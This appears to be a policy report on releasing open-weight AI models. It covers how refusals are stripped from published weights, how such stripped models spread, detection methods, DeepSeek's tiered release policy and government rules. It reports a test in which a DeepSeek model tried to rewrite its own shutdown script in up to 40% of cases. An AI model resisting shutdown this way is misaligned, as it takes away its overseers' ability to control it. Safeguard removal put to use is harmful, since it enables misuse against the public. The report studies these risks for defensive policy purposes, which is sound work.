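| Input and output filters | The model answers a harmful request | The user can leave them out |
| Account checks | The text does not show who is asking | The user needs no account |
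| Usage monitoring | Each exchange looks harmless by itself | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The attacker keeps trying | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Patching and withdrawal | A weakness appears after release | Old copies keep working |

Casper and colleagues note that some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, publish safety classifiers with their open models. Like a published probe, these classifiers protect only if whoever runs the model also chooses to run them. A developer can also require a login to download a model, but anyone who has the model can post a copy that needs no login.

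The remaining options are to delay full access, trace what happens to copies of the model, involve the companies that store or run them, and make harmful knowledge harder to use.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and publishes the weights last. It might start with a small group of testers and then offer a hosted service to everyone. Until the weights are published, all five layers stay in place, and the developer can still fix or cancel the release.

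Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could also offer hosted fine-tuning at this stage without restricting the training data, to see what people would try to do with the weights. They also describe technical halfway stages. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the two parts must communicate for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small. Another method would let users run an encrypted model that only accepts inputs encrypted by the developer. Current versions are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than Beam has.

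Staged release is good at revealing accidents and unexpected uses, but it reveals less about determined attackers, who have little reason to expose their plans on a monitored service if they expect to have the weights in a few weeks. Its protection also ends once the weights are released. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, although some developers may have used it without saying so.

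### How widely modified models circulate

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the audit of 8,600 modified models that Muhamed and colleagues cite. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, for words that people use to advertise models without safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

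Those figures count repository entries, many of which are copies of the same model in different formats. The search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a safeguard. People may download the same model again when they set up a new machine, so there were probably far fewer than 43 million users. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

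Sokhansanj also tested whether the advertised changes were real. Twenty of the modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a newer and more detailed count. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and finds 12,360 entries related to removing safeguards. Only 3,471 of these were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper hardware, and the rest were training datasets and merged models. A language model sorted the entries without human checks, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

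The growth in modified models is easier to establish than their total number. After new software automated much of the modification work in late 2025, the number of new modified models rose from about 89 to about 338 a month. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

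Some companies now sell access to models whose refusals have been removed. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a startup in Palo Alto offers a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with its refusals removed. The startup advertises it for security testing that other models refuse to do, and says its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned such a model from an independent developer and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. Other people have since posted 73 repackaged copies of that model.

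This was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large service that gives access to many companies' models and found that only one of its 529 models was of this kind.

### Tracing models and removing them

Repositories and hosting companies can apply rules to modified models only if they recognise them as modified. Sellers often advertise the change in the model's name, but they could easily stop if such names led to removal.

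A developer can make a model recognisable by building a watermark, a hidden pattern, into its weights or behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Another way to recognise a model is to compare its weights with another model's and infer which descends from which. This works for a single pair, but mapping a whole repository would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle models with several parents.

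A repository could test whether someone has removed a model's refusals instead of tracing the model's origin. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) combines two signals to do this. The first is how strongly the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests, compared with a reference model. It misses some kinds of removal that affect several directions. The second is a characteristic pattern in the changed weights, which catches those cases but also flags some harmless changes. On 273 models, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.95, better than either signal alone. It averaged 89% accuracy across modified and unmodified models from unseen families.

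The test is useful for checking a suspicious model, but not for deleting models automatically. Suppose 12,000 of the 2 million models in a repository are stripped, and the test classifies 89% of each kind correctly. It would find about 10,700 of the stripped models and wrongly flag about 219,000 others. The real share of false alarms may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included hard-to-classify harmless models. A repository could also check the most popular models first, since Sokhansanj found that models from five accounts made up 61% of the downloads.

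Testing every language model on Hugging Face by asking it harmful questions would require more than 13 years for installation alone, if the models were installed one after another. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that the site hosted 700,000 language models in June 2024 and that each takes at least ten minutes to install.

Taking a model down also comes late if people have already copied it. 10a Labs reports that three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so intervention could focus on them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but copies of those models remain available elsewhere. New accounts could also take over the work, because much of it is automated. The developer of one popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he is preparing to keep it available if repositories take such models down, according to WYSU's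 *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Repository rules can still make stripped models harder to find and slow the spread of new ones. But they also hinder legitimate uses of these models, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks that WYSU mentions. Restricting downloads to verified users would preserve more of that work than deleting the models, but any of those users could share a copy.

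### Duties for companies that run models

Hadley proposes extending duties beyond developers to repositories, hosting platforms and companies that run models for others. He argues that the companies running the models are well placed to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale.

The main argument for placing safeguards at the company that hosts a model is that this would restore protections lost when a developer publishes the weights. A company that runs a model and sells its answers can filter exchanges, verify customers, monitor accounts, limit requests and withdraw the model. These safeguards can still apply when the weights are public, as long as the attacker needs the company to run the model.

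Many attackers would need it for models too large for a home computer, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Hadley. The proposal would also require companies that now sell stripped models openly to know who their customers are, even if the law let them keep selling them.

The largest gap in external safeguards is private hardware. Someone who runs a stripped model on their own computer has, in Hadley's words, "no account, no logging, no content filtering", and no provider can cut them off. People can already run most modified models this way. Sokhansanj found that the most common model size was about 8 billion parameters and the most common storage requirement was about 16 gigabytes, which suits a good home graphics card.

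Many small servers also run outside the large hosting companies. TechInformed reports that the security firms SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries over 293 days. The figure doesn't show how many of these machines ran stripped models, but a regulator that wrote rules for a few dozen hosting companies would miss all of the machines.

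Safeguards are also harder to apply when a company rents out processors, because, unlike a company that sells a model's answers, it may not know which model is running. It would have to inspect its customers' private work to find out. It could more easily verify the identity of anyone who rents enough processors to run a very large model, but attackers could still use a provider in a country that doesn't require such checks.

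The proposal is therefore most useful while only models too large for private hardware have the dangerous abilities. It will become less useful as smaller models improve and home computers become more powerful. Even then, it could keep stripped models from people who lack the skill or equipment to run one themselves and who could otherwise get access just by opening an account.

### Protections that work whichever model the attacker uses

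Some safeguards apply even to a model that has been stripped of its refusals and runs on a private computer, because they protect what the attacker wants to reach. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA from a manufacturer. The manufacturer can compare the order with genetic sequences from known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening doesn't depend on the model's activations, so disabling refusal doesn't affect it.

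That makes screening a good candidate for an independent layer, though its independence isn't guaranteed. A capable model might help a customer appear legitimate, which would make failures of the two layers correlated. Screening also protects little if an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair software before attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly published flaw and most users take 30 days to install the repair. Those users are exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. If users then install repairs within five days, it falls to four days, even though attackers still need only one.

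Defenders have an advantage as long as the best models are closed. WYSU reports that security researchers told NPR that companies using those models to find and repair flaws may stay ahead of attackers who rely on open ones. But open models are less than a year behind, according to the same report, so an organisation that takes longer than that to repair its software loses the advantage.

Other harms have no comparable checkpoint. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worries most about stripped models encouraging people who are already considering violence. Such a conversation can do harm without a supplier approving an order, and there is no software to patch.

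## What do developers and governments require before weights are published?

Most safeguards around a hosted model stop working once its developer publishes the weights, so the decision to publish is the last reliable chance to intervene. As of December 2026, the rules for that decision are mostly voluntary commitments by developers. Some governments require developers to assess and report on their most capable models, but they rarely require a particular result before publication.

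The rules also differ in whether they depend on safeguards surviving release. A rule that lets a developer publish a model because it refuses dangerous requests does depend on this, and the tampering experiments of Hossain and colleagues give little reason to believe that refusals survive. A rule avoids this problem if it requires the developer to judge the model by what it can do once the refusals are gone.

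### DeepSeek's two channels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and says it wants to manage their risks while keeping their benefits.

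It isn't clear whether DeepSeek's policy is in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, and relies on copies that other people saved.

DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. The policy requires separate approval for each, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model cleared for hosting may still be unfit for open release. This division is sensible because attackers get very different access to the same model through each channel.

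In an evaluation from the previous week, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation commissioned by DeepSeek, tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with being shut down. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. An assessment of the weights based only on the guarded version would have underestimated this rate by a factor of more than three.

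### Three tiers and their reference models

DeepSeek's tests are meant to answer three questions about a model: what it can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of existing models. One consists of the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other of the leading models that users can reach only through a controlled interface. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

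| Tier | Position in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, completed test without guardrails, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

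DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each of the four areas and ignores its overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). A model that trails the best open models in biology, manipulation and loss of control but matches the leading closed models at hacking would be L1 in the first three areas and L3 in hacking. The L3 conditions would decide whether DeepSeek may publish it, because anyone who downloads the weights also gets the hacking ability. An average over the four areas could hide the L3 rating.

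A model's tier depends partly on what other developers have released. If a rival publishes a stronger open model next month, a DeepSeek model that is L2 today could become L1 without any change to its weights. Researchers disagree about whether existing models are the right baseline.

For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to apply its mitigations strictly and give priority to those that still work after release. It also has to complete a test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. The priority given to lasting mitigations is the most useful part of the policy for open weights, because it accounts for the fact that many safeguards won't last. But the policy doesn't require mitigations to last, and DeepSeek can decide against a staged release after considering one.

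The mitigations that 程 lists show how much depends on this preference. DeepSeek screens its pretraining data, trains the finished model on labelled examples of good behaviour, and puts filters around its hosted service. Only the data screening might protect published weights for long, and the policy, as 程 reports it, doesn't specify what the screening removes.

### The safety margin

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek intends never to reach. 观察者网 reports that the company uses five red lines across the four areas. They come from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line specifies the setting in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible.

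To publish an L3 model, DeepSeek must find that the remaining risk is far enough below the red lines, and must record the margin internally. Its risk estimates must state each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much risk the model adds, both by itself and together with other contributions. The combined risk matters for open weights because published models accumulate, the concern Wallace and colleagues raised when they tested gpt-oss.

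It is hard to say how large the margin should be without numbers. Suppose a red line is at 100 on a risk scale and DeepSeek estimates a model at 70. The margin of 30 looks sufficient if the estimate could be wrong by 10, but if it could be wrong by 40, the model might already be past the red line. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

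If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removing the capability is the least reliable option for open weights because fine-tuning often restores the removed knowledge.

### Which guardrails come off?

Reports differ on which models DeepSeek must test without guardrails. 程 lists the test among the conditions for L2, which could mean that L1 models are exempt. But 观察者网, 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that DeepSeek must test every model intended for open release this way. The more plausible reading, which reconciles the reports, is that every candidate is tested and the L2 list only adds that the committee can't approve a model before the test is complete. DeepSeek would also have trouble assigning a tier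 without the test, since service filters can make a model look less capable than it is.

The guardrails here are the hosted service's protections. 赵 describes the test as approximating what outsiders would have once they held the weights. The test looks incomplete because the press accounts do not mention DeepSeek also suppressing the model's own refusals, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

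Without such a step, a model could end up in too low a tier, because a tester who records refusals as failures will rate a capable model that refuses below a weaker one that complies. If DeepSeek tested a model like the original gpt-oss, which refused every question on one biology test, the model might look like L1 in biology and go through the standard procedure.

The question about a model's tendencies has a similar weakness. Liu explains DeepSeek's reasoning that a model able to deceive people, but with no tendency to do so, is a different case from one with both. This distinction is useful when the worry is that an unmodified model will behave badly by itself. It helps much less with deliberate misuse, because attackers first change the model's tendency to refuse. A reassuring answer about tendencies should therefore count for something when assessing loss-of-control risks, but for very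 little when assessing cyberattack and biological risks.

### Who checks DeepSeek's decision?

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. DeepSeek also requires that the people who evaluate a model be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. These rules guard against a product team approving its own work, but everyone who votes may still work for a company that benefits from the release. Liu notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such commitments when safety and commercial interests conflict.

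Outsiders will get part of the evidence. In the model card that accompanies each release, DeepSeek has to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any external ones) and give its reasons for publishing. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. A reader could therefore learn that DeepSeek found a sufficient margin for an L3 model without learning how large it was.

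After release, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and to accept complaints. Its licences and terms of use are supposed to cover the four kinds of harm, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them with almost no conditions. Stricter terms might not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a survey of open-weight AI and its regulation, cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited this.

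### Other publishers of open weights

In a July 2025 survey, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers should publish an advanced model's weights. One company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another released a comparable one after minimal evaluation. DeepSeek's policy is one sign that practice has changed since the survey, but developers still write their own rules.

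METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, which have all published open weights. The comparison does not cover Mistral or three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open models compete with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The elements METR describes include capability thresholds, above which a model needs new safeguards, and weight security, which means keeping unauthorised people from getting the weights. Together they limit open release even where a policy doesn't mention it, because a developer that promises to protect the weights of any model above a threshold from theft can hardly publish them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says weights need protection because someone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards trained into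 the model. Google's rule therefore does not depend on refusals surviving release. However, it applies only above the thresholds, and a developer that tests a model with its refusals intact may wrongly conclude that the model is below them.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, it applied that threshold to retrained versions of the model as well as the original. Other developers are not required to run this test or the shorter one that Thinking Machines ran on Inkling.

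Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework rules out releasing a model in the high-risk category until mitigations have lowered the risk. Whether this rule works for open weights depends on whether Meta counts refusals as a mitigation. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against the framework, and that the framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. They also found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. As of mid-2025, neither company had published the kind of assessment that would include a tampering test.

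观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before publishing the weights. In principle this is better than relying on refusals, but how long the reduction lasts depends on whether the companies keep the skill out of training or only suppress it afterwards. Either way, the models may lose some ordinary programming ability.

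### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable models, including open ones. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion.

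The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters for every token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. Many large open models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but until it does, the developer of a very capable open model may have none of the extra duties. The drafters of the EU's guidance on systemic risk expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to *AI Act Documents*.

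That guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) tells providers they can rely on the chapter to meet their legal duties, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Providers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that they meet them.

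The Code comes closer than most rules to addressing whether safeguards survive release. Signatories commit to mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must consider how they distribute the model. Taken literally, this is very demanding for open weights, because a model whose only protection is refusal would probably fail. The provider of an open model with systemic risk would therefore have to show that the model is acceptable without its refusals, or keep the weights private. How strict this is in practice depends on what the Commission accepts as sufficiently robust. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

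The Code is less demanding about what happens after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor at that stage and directs developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

People who strip refusals from a published model mostly escape these duties. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested treating someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Legal responsibility therefore stays with the original developer, who no longer controls the copies.

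### The United States

The US government had no enforceable rules specifically for open weights when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025. In January of that year, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting. The risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, was voluntary. A senior White House adviser had also spoken in favour of American leadership in open-weight models.

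The main federal addition in autumn 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Thinking Machines or Reflection AI, which published the weights of Inkling and Beam in 2026.

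California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, places binding duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new model. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights.

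California law makes a large developer's voluntary promise legally binding, at least while the promise remains in the developer's framework. It does not require a tampering test or forbid the release of a model that fails one. A company that promised in its framework to publish weights only after testing the model with refusals removed would break the law by skipping the test, but the state would have little to enforce on that point if the framework didn't mention refusals. Smaller companies can publish weights with fewer obligations, although a copy of their model with refusals removed would be no less dangerous.

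### China

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the special problems of advanced AI. A model could therefore satisfy these rules and still give dangerous help after someone removed its refusals.

Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support has played a substantial role in the development of Chinese open-weight models, but that nothing guarantees it will continue. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, and also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the call for openness as a decision to accept any risk, since the government has long insisted on both development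 and security.

China's October 2026 proposal to control AI exports could give the government a direct say in whether weights are published. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers 23 technologies, exempts those already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Because of the exemption, the controls would mainly affect a model's first release, which is the only point at which control over weights can work.

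If China adopts the draft, an export licence would be a stronger barrier than DeepSeek's policy, because the company could not waive it. But its value as a safeguard would depend on the evidence used to decide whether to grant it. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one of its aims, and to pursue that aim, officials would need to know what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals. DeepSeek's test without service guardrails would give them only part of that information.

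## How should removable safeguards count in a decision to publish weights?

A developer that has tested a model with its refusals intact and again with them removed still has to decide which result should determine whether to publish the weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should report both, because the test without safeguards measures how dangerous the model is and the test with them shows how well they contain that danger. If the weights are published, the test with safeguards applies only to people who don't modify the model.

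A developer could follow one of three rules:

- Full credit: judge the model as it behaves on release, refusals included.
- No credit: judge it as if someone had already stripped the refusals.
- Measured credit: lower the estimate of harm only as far as tests show that the work of removing refusals would stop attackers.

### Three rules, four models

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting what would have happened without AI. Adding a term for refusals gives

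added harm per year = attackers × share who get the model's help × added chance of success × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 attackers a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and the developer will accept up to $30 million of added harm a year. The model as released helps 2% of attackers, and 20% are willing and able to strip its refusals. The share who get help is then 2% under full credit, 20% under measured credit and 100% under no credit.

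| Added chance of success | Full credit | Measured credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.2m | $2m | $10m |
| 1 point | $2m | $20m | $100m |
| 3 points | $6m | $60m | $300m |
| 20 points | $40m | $400m | $2,000m |

All three rules allow the weakest model and reject the strongest, but they differ on the two in between. The 1-point model fails only under no credit, and the 3-point model passes only under full credit.

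Giving removable safeguards full credit is hard to defend when Hossain and colleagues defeated the safeguards of all 21 models they tested. Some models also refuse little to begin with. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when the British and American institutes tested it.

Measured credit is the most accurate rule in principle. It gives the same answer as no credit if nothing hinders removal, and the same as full credit if removal is impossible. But the 20% figure holds only if every attacker has to strip the model personally. Suppose that 90% of attackers get help once someone has shared a stripped copy. The 1-point model then causes harm at a rate of $90 million a year instead of $20 million. If the copy appears after a week, the first year's total is about $89 million. The refusals would have to hold for more than ten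 months to keep that total below $30 million. Russinovich reports that stripped copies of popular models now appear within days.

A tampering test also gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, therefore calls for wider uncertainty in risk estimates for open models than for hosted ones. It also goes further than giving removable safeguards no credit, because it assesses a model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, which can add skills as well as remove refusals.

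The argument for giving removable safeguards some credit is that many potential attackers are neither skilled nor persistent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, assumes that sophisticated attackers remove safeguards at will but that the safeguards still deter opportunists. Deterrence is plausible for someone acting on impulse, but less so for someone willing to spend ten minutes looking for a copy with the safeguards already removed.

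Giving removable safeguards no credit is the better default, with an exception for a developer who can show that a safeguard would hold for months against attackers who share their results. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has the best chance of meeting that standard, since an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is still worthwhile under any of the rules, because most people will use the model unmodified.

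### Compared with what?

The formula counts only added harm, so the answer depends on what the developer assumes attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm marginal risk. It is the extra risk to society from an open model compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it:

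1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since then, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis today.

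OpenAI made this kind of comparison between gpt-oss and existing open models, and the results suggested that publishing the weights would add little. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best models on one test of practical biology knowledge were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A comparison with the world before these models existed would have been much less reassuring.

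### A baseline that rises with each release

Suppose developers score models from 0 to 100 for dangerous capability, and agree to publish a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the strongest open model. The scale and scores are again invented. Developer C has not joined the agreement.

| Release | Score | Strongest open model before it | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 44 | 40 | 4 | Passes |
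| Developer B | 48 | 44 | 4 | Passes |
| Developer C | 60 | 48 | 12 | Would fail, but C publishes anyway |
| Developer A's next model | 64 | 60 | 4 | Passes |

A's second model is 24 points above the starting level, yet it passes as easily as the first. Half of that rise came from C's release. Even without C, a series of 4-point steps would eventually have reached the same level. A fixed limit of 50 would have allowed the first two models and ruled out A's second.

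*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this approach a slippery slope, and rejects it for open weights in particular because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn that it lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models in this way. DeepSeek's tiers, which rank a model against the strongest open and closed ones, have the same weakness.

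A can reasonably reply that once C's model is public, attackers can use that, so withholding a similar model deprives honest users and protects almost nobody. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if attackers know C's model would help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. If A is better known than C, its model could draw the attention of attackers who did not know C's would help them.

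The reply is also weaker if A counts models that don't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

Marginal risk helps a developer predict what one release will change, but it can't show whether the accumulated risk is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it. A developer could easily report two figures, one against today's open models and one against a fixed year such as 2023. For A's second model, the figures might be 4 and 24.

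### A fixed threshold and its difficulties

If the capability threshold is fixed, one company's careless release doesn't loosen the rule for the next company. Anterola and colleagues argue for common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, because companies' current definitions differ too much to compare easily. A company could still set itself a stricter limit.

The threshold can account for how a model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and may be higher than 1 for open weights. Suppose a hosted model would add $10 million of harm a year, and an exposure factor of five for open weights would raise this to $50 million. With a limit of $30 million, the developer could host the model but not publish its weights. The Concordia and Z.ai framework likewise recommends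 lower capability thresholds for open weights.

One objection is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe their exposure factors as illustrative assumptions. Even the existing level of harm is uncertain. They cite an estimate that global cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion of harm based on the first figure and $166 million based on the second. In biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

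Another objection is that the same capability can become less dangerous as defences improve. If DNA manufacturers screened every order, or companies fixed software flaws within days, a model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable next year. The Concordia and Z.ai framework therefore considers society's ability to absorb harm when setting thresholds. This is sensible as long as the developer has evidence that defences have improved; otherwise, the adjustment could become another way for the limit to drift upwards.

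A fixed threshold also binds only those who accept it. If C ignores the limit, A loses users and the public still faces C's model. This is a reason to make the rule apply to everyone, though no government can currently do this across borders.

### What a passed test leaves open

Any threshold relies on tests that describe a model on one day, while its published weights can circulate for years. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a way to defeat a model's defences, the chance that they do so within five years is

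1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If someone finds a new way to remove a model's safeguards, the operator of a hosted model can patch the model or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights can't do either to copies people have already downloaded, so the method will work on all of them. Before publishing, the developer therefore has to consider how likely the safeguards are to hold over the model's useful life.

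Old models lose some of their importance. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, and attackers will prefer newer models. This is less true in biology, where a model that could guide someone to a dangerous virus would remain dangerous even after a better one existed. The fact that published weights cannot be recalled should therefore count for more where defences improve slowly.

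### What waiting is worth

Developers can publish a hosted model's weights later, but can't take published weights back. Waiting therefore has value if they might learn something in the meantime.

In another invented example, publishing a model's weights would bring $10 million of benefits a month for two years, but there is a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would cost $1 billion. Publishing now is worth $240 million minus an expected loss of $100 million, or $140 million. Suppose the developer instead spends three months on tests and cancels the release if the tests reveal the danger.

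| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | $140m |
| Wait, with tests certain to reveal the danger | $189m |
| Wait, with tests that reveal it half the time | about $150m |
| Wait and learn nothing | $110m |

Waiting can also give defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how much. It found that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests.

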